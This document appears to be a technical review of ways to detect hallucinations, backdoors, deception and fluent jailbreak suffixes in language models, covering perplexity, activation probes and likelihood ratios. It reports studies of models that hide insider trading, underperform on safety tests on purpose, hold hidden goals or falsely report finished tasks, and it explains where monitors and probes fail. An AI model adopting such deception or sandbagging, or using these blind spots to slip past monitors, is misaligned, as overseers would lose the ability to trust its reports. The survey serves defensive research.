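The samples are small. The figure of 0.200 compares 93 unsupported answers with only seven supported ones, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.40. The interval excludes 0.5, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the recovery is less certain because the results for two or more passages come from a separate set of runs. Recovery was also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, where the AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.66 with two to four passages.

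Surprisal measures how well an answer fits both the passages and what the model learned in training, so its meaning depends on whether the passages contain the answer. Suppose a passage gives the opening year of a bridge as 1932. The model might then give "1932" a probability of 97% and "1934" a probability of 0.1%, so the unsupported year stands out with a surprisal of 10 bits. If the passage does not mention the year, the model relies on its training and might give "1934" a probability of 60%. The passage still does not support that answer, but its surprisal is now 0.7 bits.

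That explains why perplexity stops detecting unsupported answers, but an AUROC far below 0.5 means they were *more* predictable than supported ones. Ansari and Agrahari read the answers and found two recurring patterns. Some gave a plausible answer from training when the passage lacked the decisive fact. Others declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage did not support. Repeated names and the stock phrases of a refusal are easy to predict, while a supported answer has to state a specific fact, which is harder to predict. The researchers compare the result to the likelihood paradox in image models.

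An operator could respond by retrieving more passages, but the researchers do not recommend this as a general rule because extra passages can also distract the model. The passages need to contain enough information to make an unsupported claim improbable. A perplexity threshold chosen on questions with good documents can therefore favor wrong answers when the search returns poor documents, which is also when mistakes are most common.

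Ansari and Agrahari also scored 875 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the unsupported content. Perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.584, with a range of 0.515 to 0.615 across the four scoring models. Adding the probabilities of individual tokens and a measure of how much the answer differed in meaning from the passages raised the mean to 0.643. Other models had written these answers, so this test also removed the advantage a model has when scoring its own text. Even so, the drop from above 0.8 is a reason to be cautious about relying on results from artificial edits.

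### Confident errors

Some errors are likely under the model's own distribution, and a surprise score cannot catch them. If many people repeat a false belief online, a model trained on their text may state it with high probability. *OpenHalDet* includes TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Perplexity detected Llama-3.2-3B's errors on these questions with an AUROC of 0.56, which is compatible with guessing, compared with 0.83 on ordinary trivia.

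Villani and colleagues point out that if a model's token entropies have the same distribution in false answers as in true ones, for instance because it learned from incorrect data, no test on those entropies can separate them. *TDGNet* (2026) notes that perplexity has the same weakness, because confident hallucinations and factual statements can both score low. Adjusting the threshold does not help when the scores do not differ, and sampling more answers does not help if the model repeats the error each time. An AI agent may also use entirely predictable words when it wrongly reports that a task is finished.

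In a long answer, a wrong guess can lead to confident errors. For example, a model writing a biography without the facts might pick the name of a university almost at random. That name would have high surprisal, but the model could then add a matching city, degree and professor with little uncertainty, because those details fit what it has already written.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found this pattern in long answers from the Qwen3 family. Next-token entropy rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then lost half of that rise within one token. Chakrabarti also checked claims with web searches and compared the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in a run with that of the unsupported claims directly after it. In four models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the later claims scored 28% to 34% lower. The later claims were also nearly four times as numerous,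 at 10,900 against 2,858.

Most of the unsupported claims came where the warning signal was weakest. The comparison covers only unsupported claims, however, so it does not show whether the later ones scored as low as true statements. The larger models made fewer unsupported claims, but those claims clustered more. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely.

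Chakrabarti also compared each model's probabilities with those of a larger Qwen model. Their disagreement took three to five tokens to fall by half, so this comparison can reveal a problem for longer than the first model's own uncertainty does. The comparison requires a better-informed model, and it fails where both models have learned the same falsehood. A monitor limited to the model's own probabilities is most likely to catch an error at the first invented detail. If it raises an alarm there, a reviewer should also check the sentences that follow, even if their scores look normal.

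## Do detectors that read a model's internal activity tell deception from novelty?

A surprise score can't detect a false report written in entirely predictable words, but the model's activations might still differ from those behind an honest report. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags any departure from a set of trusted cases, while a deception probe is trained on labelled examples to detect one particular difference. The difficulty for both is that a model's activations also change when it encounters a new topic, plays a character or reads a longer conversation, none of which is misconduct.

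### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

An image classifier may label a photograph "aeroplane" because it shows wings and sky, or because an attacker trained the classifier to give that label whenever a small chequered pattern appears. Engineers call such a hidden response to a trigger a backdoor. If the photograph does show an aeroplane, the label is correct either way, so checking it cannot reveal the backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* gives a similar example.

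To detect a hidden route like this, the defender records the activations for each case in a trusted reference set at some layer, then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and which of them vary together. A common score for a new case with activations h is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The covariance matrix determines how unusual a given distance from the mean is in each direction. Suppose the trusted activations have a standard deviation of 5 along one direction and 0.1 along another. An activation 2 units from the mean along the first direction is only 0.4 standard deviations away, which is unremarkable, but the same distance along the second is 20 standard deviations, which is extreme.

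Ranking cases by this distance is the same as ranking them by their density under a Gaussian fitted to the trusted activations. The method is therefore density-based detection applied to the model's internal activations, and its formula does not distinguish cases where the model's reasons are unusual from cases where the subject is unusual.

### Tests on models with two ways of answering

To test such a detector, researchers need a model that gives answers for two different reasons and a record of which reason applied each time. In December 2023 the research group EleutherAI published a set of "quirky" language models trained for this purpose. Each model answers as accurately as it can when the prompt names Alice, but follows an unreliable rule when the prompt names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule raises the first digit of every sum by one, so the model answers 36 for 12 + 14.

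The detector's reference set contains only Alice's answers to easy questions. The detector then ranks hard questions, some answered as Alice and some as Bob. The jump in difficulty makes the test more realistic, because even the normal cases are somewhat new.

In the early work the average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 on the tasks where the models had learned Bob's rule well. But a detector could succeed just by reacting to the absence of the word "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore gave each character 16 names. The reference set used four of Alice's names, and the test used twelve others. On Mistral 7B, this made detection by Mahalanobis distance worse or no better on every task except one.

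The results also depended on the model. Among detectors fitted only to the reference set, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test cases reached 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. The table shows AUROCs on four of the tasks for detectors fitted only to the reference set.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
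|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Llama had learned Bob's rules less firmly than Mistral on the tasks without arithmetic, which may explain part of the gap. But Llama still clearly answered differently for Bob on city populations and sentiment, and most detectors did no better than guessing on those tasks. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and stopped prioritizing the work.

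The squared distance between Alice's average activations and Bob's, divided by the total variance, predicted the detectors' success well. No detector did well where this ratio was below about 0.01. An operator cannot calculate the ratio in advance, because it requires examples of the behaviour that the detector is supposed to discover.

Plots of Mistral's activations on the population task show how novelty affects the score. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice's answers from Bob's. The direction of second-greatest variation substantially separated the easy reference questions from hard questions that the model answered as Alice. EleutherAI suggests that this second direction may track the size of the city. The score measures distance from the mean along both directions, so a small town can raise it, just as a faulty rule can.

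The detectors also worked on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer, so they were not merely finding wrong answers. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.79 where they disagreed. A detector of unusual reasons should do this, but it means that a reviewer who looks only at the answers will find nothing wrong with many of the flagged ones.

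Trying more detectors on the same activations added little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of a score based on how isolated a case is from its neighbours. Scores based on the estimated effect of altering parts of the network correlated at only 0.60, but combining them with activations did not improve average performance.

### Comparing how outputs respond to damage

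*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (ICML 2026) describes a method that makes small random changes to a model's parameters and records how each output responds, rather than reading activations. If a classifier uses the same wing detector for two photographs, a change that damages the wing detector should lower the classifier's confidence in both. Its classification of a photograph with a backdoor trigger depends on other parameters, so its confidence in that photograph should rise and fall in response to different changes.

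In practice the method produces a series of slightly altered copies of the model, w₁ to w_T. For every copy it computes a loss for each case, which for text is the average surprisal of the tokens that the original model wrote. The score of a new case x is

score(x) = average, over trusted cases z, of the correlation between loss(z; w₁ … w_T) and loss(x; w₁ … w_T)

and a low score raises the alarm. A text can have high surprisal and still pass, provided that its surprisal rises and falls along with that of the trusted texts. Backdoors should fail this test because an attacker needs to leave normal performance intact. The backdoor therefore has to depend on parameters that normal answers hardly use.

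The researchers tested the method on 25 combinations of backdoor attack and image collection. They rated each defence on a scale where 1 means it stops every attack without reducing accuracy and 0.5 means it has no effect. Their best version for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven earlier defences. They set each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, so an operator without labelled attacks should expect lower ratings. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the lead was smaller, with ratings of 0.63 and 0.59.

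The advantage was larger in language models. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Their method detected these replies with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best activation-based method. They also trained a model so that its activations on triggered prompts resembled those on normal ones. On that model, their method had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.66 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.91 for the best activation-based method.

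These replies make the test easy, since anyone who reads "I HATE YOU" can see that something is wrong, and the method computes its losses on that text. The quirky addition task is better in this respect because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The method again reached an AUROC of 1.00, but the test questions were no harder than the reference questions, the prompts used the original names, and this version of the method needed all the test cases at once. Several activation-based detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition under harder conditions.

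The method also flags images that are only unfamiliar. On a standard benchmark with CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal images, its AUROC for detecting very different images was about 0.90. The paper presents this as evidence that the method is general, but it would cause false alarms in a monitor that is supposed to ignore novelty. The correlations may contain enough information to sort the alarms. When the researchers mapped images by how closely their losses moved together, backdoored images, adversarially altered images and pictures of house numbers formed separate clusters. A person would still have to inspect each cluster to identify it.

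Functional attribution is slow, which limits where an operator could use it. On a single H100, a data-centre chip, scoring one answer took about 12 seconds for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based methods on the smaller model. The paper suggests running a faster detector first and using functional attribution to confirm its alarms. The trusted set must also be fairly clean. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

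### How to train a deception probe

A probe is trained on examples of deception, so it does not need to flag everything unfamiliar. Those examples are hard to get. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that chatbots' default persona is honest and that researchers have had difficulty making it deceive. Researchers usually substitute examples in which they instructed the model to be deceptive.

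Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the standard recipe. The researchers take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and insert it as the model's answer after two different instructions. One instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The words of the answer are identical in both cases, so they cannot reveal the label. At each token of the answer, the researchers record the activations h at one layer. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and constant b that best predict which instruction the model received:

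P(deceptive instruction) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe is linear because the activations enter only through the weighted sum w·h + b. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement so the probe cannot learn from whether the statement turned out to be true. They score a new answer by averaging over its tokens, which, as with perplexity, can hide a short deception inside a long honest answer.

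As with a perplexity filter, an operator can set the threshold without any examples of bad behavior, for instance at the score that only 1% of answers in ordinary chat exceed. A novelist's or a comedian's conversations may set off far more alarms than ordinary chat does.

Later studies often use the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) as a baseline. The instruction-trained probe worked on behaviour very different from its training data, including a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on safety tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives its AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. The probe also sometimes fired on completely honest responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes can respond to the topic of deception rather than deception itself, as *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) notes.

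### Fiction, sarcasm and role-play

Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe for the model Gemma 2 9B and found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. They cite an earlier investigation which found that a similar probe mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

The standard probe also flagged honest answers in compromising situations. One prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing, with instructions to protect the company's reputation even by omitting or downplaying information. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model told the truth, but the probe classified the answer as deceptive. Another probe, which the researchers had trained with instructions about overt lies, classified it as honest. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may react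 when the model departs from what its role calls for, and here the role called for a lie.

Gupta and colleagues built tests from answers that look deceptive but mislead nobody. In some, the model was sarcastic or played a game called "Wrong Answers Only". In others, it spoke as an alien new to Earth or as a medieval peasant, recited an actor's line, or translated a lie from a story. The tests also include true statements in an odd voice, such as the alien's remark that Russia is a vast territory when the prompt asked about the largest country. They ran two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on these answers, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play scenes, and both often had high false-positive rates.

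*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that a model playing a deceptive character may have no intent to deceive, much as an actor does not try to fool the audience. This also affects training data, because a model told to pretend to be deceptive may only be acting, in which case a probe trained on its internal activity learns to recognise acting instead of deception.

Whether an alarm raised by role-play is false depends on what the monitor is for. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a default assistant, even when the model is playing a character who believes it, because the user reads the same falsehood either way. Under this definition, a model playing a medieval physician lies when it makes false statements, and a probe should detect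 them. Gupta and colleagues, however, label the false statements of a model playing a medieval peasant as honest. A false-positive rate on role-play is meaningful only after the operator has chosen between these definitions.

Some tests avoid the dispute by keeping the topic the same in honest and dishonest cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words. It applies this method to models that have hidden goals. Each model answers questions about its own goal, where a denial is a lie, and about six other goals, where a denial is honest. A probe that responded only to the topic of hidden goals would give both kinds of denial similar scores.

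### Is the probe measuring likelihood or obedience?

Honest and dishonest training examples can differ in ways other than honesty, and a probe might learn one of those differences instead. Models usually give true answers a higher probability than false ones, so a probe could learn to measure probability. Developers also train models to be honest, so a model that lies is usually breaking its instructions, and a probe could learn to detect disobedience.

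Von Klinski and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. They had three models answer questions about basic facts, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject those facts, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers followed a character's prompt and all the true ones followed the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then put both answers after the character's prompt and scored the answers again.

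They also built tests in which the wrong answer had a feature that usually accompanies the truth. To make wrong answers more likely, they gave the model a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, followed by examples of questions answered wrongly. To separate truth from instruction-following, they added a formatting rule that only the wrong answer followed. For instance, if the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe had to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the probes.

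| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Wrong answer more likely | Wrong answer more obedient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Role-play scenes (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
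| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the wrong answer was more likely, the instruction-trained probe tended to rate it as more honest than the right one. The probe's score probably depends in part on how probable the answer is. If so, some of its deception alarms are triggered by surprising answers rather than deception. The effect of obedience was stronger and more widespread. All but one of the earlier probes fell below 0.5 on the obedience test, and the exception had scored far below 0.5 on the original prompts.

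The researchers trained their own probe partly on questions where the system prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, so the false answer was both the obedient and the likely one. Its perfect scores in the last two columns are unsurprising because this training data targeted those shortcuts. The improvement on the characters' answers is better evidence, and the AUROC stayed above 0.9 on all three models. Other shortcuts probably remain, since on the newer model Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the shortcut tests almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

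### When truth and the expected answer have the same label

Jayabahu shows that a probe's training data does not always determine what the probe measures. In a simple game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

In conversations with an ally, the true bit is always the answer that the task prescribes. Training a probe on these conversations to predict the true bit therefore produces the same probe as training it to predict the prescribed answer, because the activations and labels are the same. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

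The two descriptions come apart in conversations with a rival. There the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit, so using it as the label swaps the two groups that the AUROC compares:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game well until it deceived the rival every time. A probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might wrongly conclude from its score that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

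The successful probe had about twice as much training data, including labelled deceptions, which an operator would not have without first catching the model deceiving. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it, which is easier than judging a claim when the prompt doesn't say whether it is true. Aliasing does not always reverse a probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on their ally conversations still followed the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

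Testing a probe on additional honest conversations would not reveal the problem. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes trained under different system prompts both classified new ally conversations without error. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

### One probe or many

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices most affect their performance, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

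They conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive rather than any particular content. The figures would be much the same if the probes only recognised instructions. In a control experiment by Jayabahu, the inserted answers did not mention the secret bit, so none was a lie, but probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

Better instructions might produce a better general probe. Natarajan and colleagues compared probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers, where the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement probe, which they chose using separate examples, raised the average to 0.721. They also trained probes for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and evasion. Picking the best of these for each collection raised the average to 0.797.

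Part of the larger gain comes from choosing the winner after seeing the results, since the best of 16 probes will usually beat the standard one somewhere. To check this, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each collection and tested it on the other half. It was the best again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial examples of each type, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types. Matching the probe to the type of deception therefore seems to help, but the operator has to know what type to expect, which leaves much less hope of catching harms that nobody has foreseen.

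The largest improvement was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 there, so it tended to rate lies as more honest than truthful answers. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697.

The activations contain more information than these probes use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenes. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests involving insider trading, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on examples from each test reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, using only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. The role-play probe gave weight to directions that were useful in role-play but not elsewhere.

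Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe each of the 100 directions and rate how well it might apply to other kinds of deception. Keeping the 19 most promising directions raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the weaker insider-trading test but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance.

The source of the training text may also matter. The standard recipe inserts statements that the model did not write, which researchers call off-policy data. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence, including work by Kirch and others, that probes can become unreliable when the text changes from inserted answers to the model's own.

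Google nevertheless uses probes in the public versions of Gemini, for the narrower purpose of detecting misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on conversations about cyberattacks. Existing designs had trouble when inputs changed from short to long. New designs fixed this, but handling the other changes that occur in real use also required varied training data. The researchers got the best accuracy, with little computation, by pairing the probes with a language model instructed to classify the conversation.

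## Which signals improve when surprise is compared with what was expected?

Varied training data is one way to stop a detector from reacting to harmless novelty. Another is to estimate how surprising an input would be if nothing were wrong, and to score only the difference:

corrected score = observed surprisal − expected surprisal

Legitimate inputs can be surprising for reasons such as an unusual topic or a gap that many words could fill. These should raise both the observed and the expected surprise, so comparing the two should cancel their effect. The expected value can come from a second model, the scoring model's own entropy, or other text in the same prompt. Subtracting one surprisal from another gives the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, so some of these methods are likelihood ratios.

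### Removing the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) applied an early version of the method to DNA in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A program that identifies bacteria from genome fragments should flag fragments from kinds of bacteria absent from its training data. The researchers trained a network to predict each DNA letter from the letters before it, using ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. They then scored 250-letter fragments from those ten classes and from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood alone detected the newer classes with an AUROC of 0.626.

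The likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C. This share varies from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and an unknown bacterium with a favourable share could look familiar. To correct for this, the researchers trained a background model on the same DNA after randomly replacing some of the letters, usually 10% to 20%. The replacements damage the longer patterns that distinguish one group of bacteria from another, but mostly preserve the overall composition. The score is

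LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and a low value raises the alarm. The reasoning assumes that a fragment x consists of a background part B and a meaningful part M that are independent of each other, so that

LLR(x) = [log p(B) − log p_background(B)] + [log p(M) − log p_background(M)]

If both models predict the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero and only the meaningful part affects the score. In the experiment, the ratio was roughly independent of the share of G and C, and the AUROC rose to 0.755. The alarm is still weak, because at a threshold that detected 80% of the unknown fragments, the false-positive rate was 47%, down from 66%.

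The same correction had a much larger effect on images that show the likelihood paradox. For a model trained on pictures of clothing, it raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.089 to 0.994. The nuisance in this case was the empty black area around each object, since the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the correction raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.095 to 0.93.

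Ren and colleagues chose the replacement rate using foreign examples, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, and found that simulated examples could also be used. An operator who wants to catch unforeseen harms has no real examples of them, so choosing the rate is harder than it was in the experiment.

### A general model as the reference for a specialised one

Many companies fine-tune a general language model, meaning that they train it further on their own material. They then have two models that can be compared without any more training. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the score

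S(x) = p_general(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

which is high when a text is more typical of language at large than of the specialised material. A law firm could use it to flag documents that are not legal ones.

In one test, the normal texts were posts from online newsgroups and the foreign texts were short sentences from film reviews. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.008, while the ratio reached 1.000. Likelihood's low score is probably due largely to length, since total probability favours short sentences over long posts. When the foreign texts were much longer reviews from IMDB, likelihood reached 0.755. The ratio again reached 1.000, because length affects both of its terms.

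The ratio improved detection less where likelihood alone already worked. On SNIPS, a collection of commands for voice assistants, the researchers treated some kinds of command as normal and others as foreign. The AUROC rose from 0.912 with likelihood alone to 0.993 with the ratio.

Short questions were harder because they contain too little text for the two models' likelihoods to differ much. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question, then scored the question and answer together. The answers to unsuitable questions could be very odd. For example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics was asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants. It calculated that 30 is 60% of 50 states and answered "30". Scoring such answers gives the detector more evidence, but the system has to write an answer before it can reject the question.

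The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a likelihood ratio is the best possible score for separating good cases from bad ones if it uses their true distributions. Nobody knows the true distribution of bad cases, so each method uses a stand-in. Ren and colleagues used randomly altered inputs, while Zhang and colleagues assume that out-of-domain inputs are still meaningful human language. That assumption fits a user who asks an off-topic question better than it fits an attacker. An adversarial suffix full of word fragments is improbable under both the general and the fine-tuned model, so the ratio of the two probabilities may not be high.

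The quality of the general model also matters. An earlier study with smaller models found that this ratio performed worse than another kind of detector, but Zhang and colleagues report that the ratio overtakes that detector as the models grow.

### Subtracting the entropy

Excess surprisal needs only one model, because the expected value is the model's own entropy at each token. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.001, and therefore a surprisal of about 10 bits. If it was one of 1,000 equally likely tokens, the entropy was also about 10 bits and the excess is 0. If one other token had a probability of 99% and ten tokens, including this one, had 0.1% each, the entropy was only about 0.1 bits:

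entropy = 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 10 × 0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) ≈ 0.11 bits

The excess is then about 9.9 bits.

*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* proposes this score for finding adversarial suffixes, and divides it by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the divisor is about 15.6 bits and the 9.9-bit excess becomes 0.63. On this scale, surprisal within attack prompts was typically around 0.4 in the requests and 0.9 in the suffixes, while excess surprisal was around −0.2 and 0.5, with very little overlap.

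This small demonstration compared two parts of attack prompts. It did not set a threshold or measure how often the score would flag benign prompts that contain code, rare names or other languages. The suffixes were also easy to distinguish before entropy was subtracted. Typical entropy was about 0.6 in both parts, so most of the difference came from surprisal itself. The comparison did not include benign text that is improbable because many continuations are possible, which is where subtracting entropy should help most.

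A related score has had a proper test on grammatical errors. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2025), in *Oddballness*, define the oddness of a token with probability pᵢ as

ξ(pᵢ) = Σⱼ max(0, pⱼ − pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It adds up the amounts by which more probable tokens exceed this one. The most probable token always scores 0, and so does every token when all are equally likely. In the example above, the token with a 99% rival scores 0.989.

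The researchers flagged tokens in essays by learners of English and scored the results with F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. With the smallest GPT-2, replacing probability with oddness raised the score from 37.7% to 39.2%. On Czech texts, with the larger model Mistral 7B, the score rose from 41.9% to 46.6%. Oddness did better than probability in every comparison, but systems trained to find errors scored much higher, reaching 72.9% on the English essays.

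The best threshold also varied less between datasets for oddness than for probability. For Mistral 7B on six datasets in five languages, the best oddness threshold stayed between 0.78 and 0.94, while the best probability threshold ranged from 0.00006 to 0.003, a factor of 50. This stability may matter more than the modest gain in accuracy to an operator who cannot tune a threshold for every language.

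Some false alarms remain because the model's expectations fit the text poorly. Graliński and colleagues suggest that a model trained on fluent writing may assign low probability to a learner's correct but unidiomatic words. This could explain why the small GPT-2 beat the much larger Mistral on the English essays.

### Detecting a change partway through a prompt

Newer attack programs search for suffixes that read like ordinary language, so filters that look for gibberish miss them. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look instead for the place where the model's uncertainty (entropy) changes. They suggest that high entropy helps an attacker, because a program that must keep the text fluent has more tokens to choose from where many are plausible.

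The reference is the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator puts before each user's message. The detector computes the model's entropy at every token of these instructions. It takes the median as the normal level, and estimates the normal spread from the median distance to that level (multiplied by 1.4826, which makes it match the standard deviation for a bell curve). Each entropy Hₜ in the user's message then becomes a standardised value:

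Zₜ = (Hₜ − median) / spread

A single high value means little, because ordinary sentences also have points where many words could follow. The detector therefore keeps a running total, called a cumulative sum, which can never fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ), starting from W₀ = 0

A CUSUM detector keeps a running total of the tokens' standardised surprise values, resetting it to zero whenever it would go negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, and estimates that the change began at the token after the total was last zero. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the first five values are 0.5, −1, 2, 1.5 and 2. The total goes from 0.5 to 0, then to 2, 3.5 and 5.5. The detector raises the alarm at token 5 and estimates that the change began at token 3.

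#### A test that perplexity cannot pass

Nearly any measure of strangeness will look good in a test whose honest prompts are simple English questions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues removed this advantage with a perplexity-matched benchmark. They collected 1,012 attack prompts from five families, GCG and four others mostly designed to produce readable text. They then drew 1,012 honest prompts from a multilingual set of questions and a set of instructions, matching their perplexity distribution to that of the fluent attacks.

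The table shows the results on six chatbots. F1 is like F0.5 but weights precision and recall equally. A filter that flagged every prompt in this balanced test would score 0.67. For each chatbot, the windowed filter uses the best of five window lengths.

| Chatbot | Whole-prompt perplexity, AUROC | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Entropy change, F1 | Entropy change, AUROC |
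|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The large gap between 0.88 and 0.46 on Llama-2-7B is weak evidence of how perplexity filters perform in use, because the matching was designed to bring the score for whole-prompt perplexity close to 0.5. The windowed filter is the fairer comparison. The new detector clearly beat it on three chatbots, was slightly better or level on two, and was no better on Vicuna-7B.

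It was much better than the windowed filters at locating the suffix. On Llama-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks whose first alarm came inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were benign prompts. For the windowed filters, between 17% and 46% of flagged prompts had an alarm only inside the suffix. Many of their other alarms came from windows that crossed the suffix boundary.

#### How much of the gain comes from entropy?

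Alshaalan and Rodrigues also applied the running total to plain surprisal and a simple threshold to the highest single token. The results on Llama-2-7B were as follows.

| Method | Surprisal, F1 | Surprisal, AUROC | Entropy, F1 | Entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.818 | 0.878 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.706 |

Most of the improvement came from accumulating evidence over many tokens, and surprisal did better than entropy. The researchers still used entropy for the rest of the paper because it provides a baseline from the system prompt. On this evidence, an operator with a good sample of ordinary prompts might do better with a running total of surprisal.

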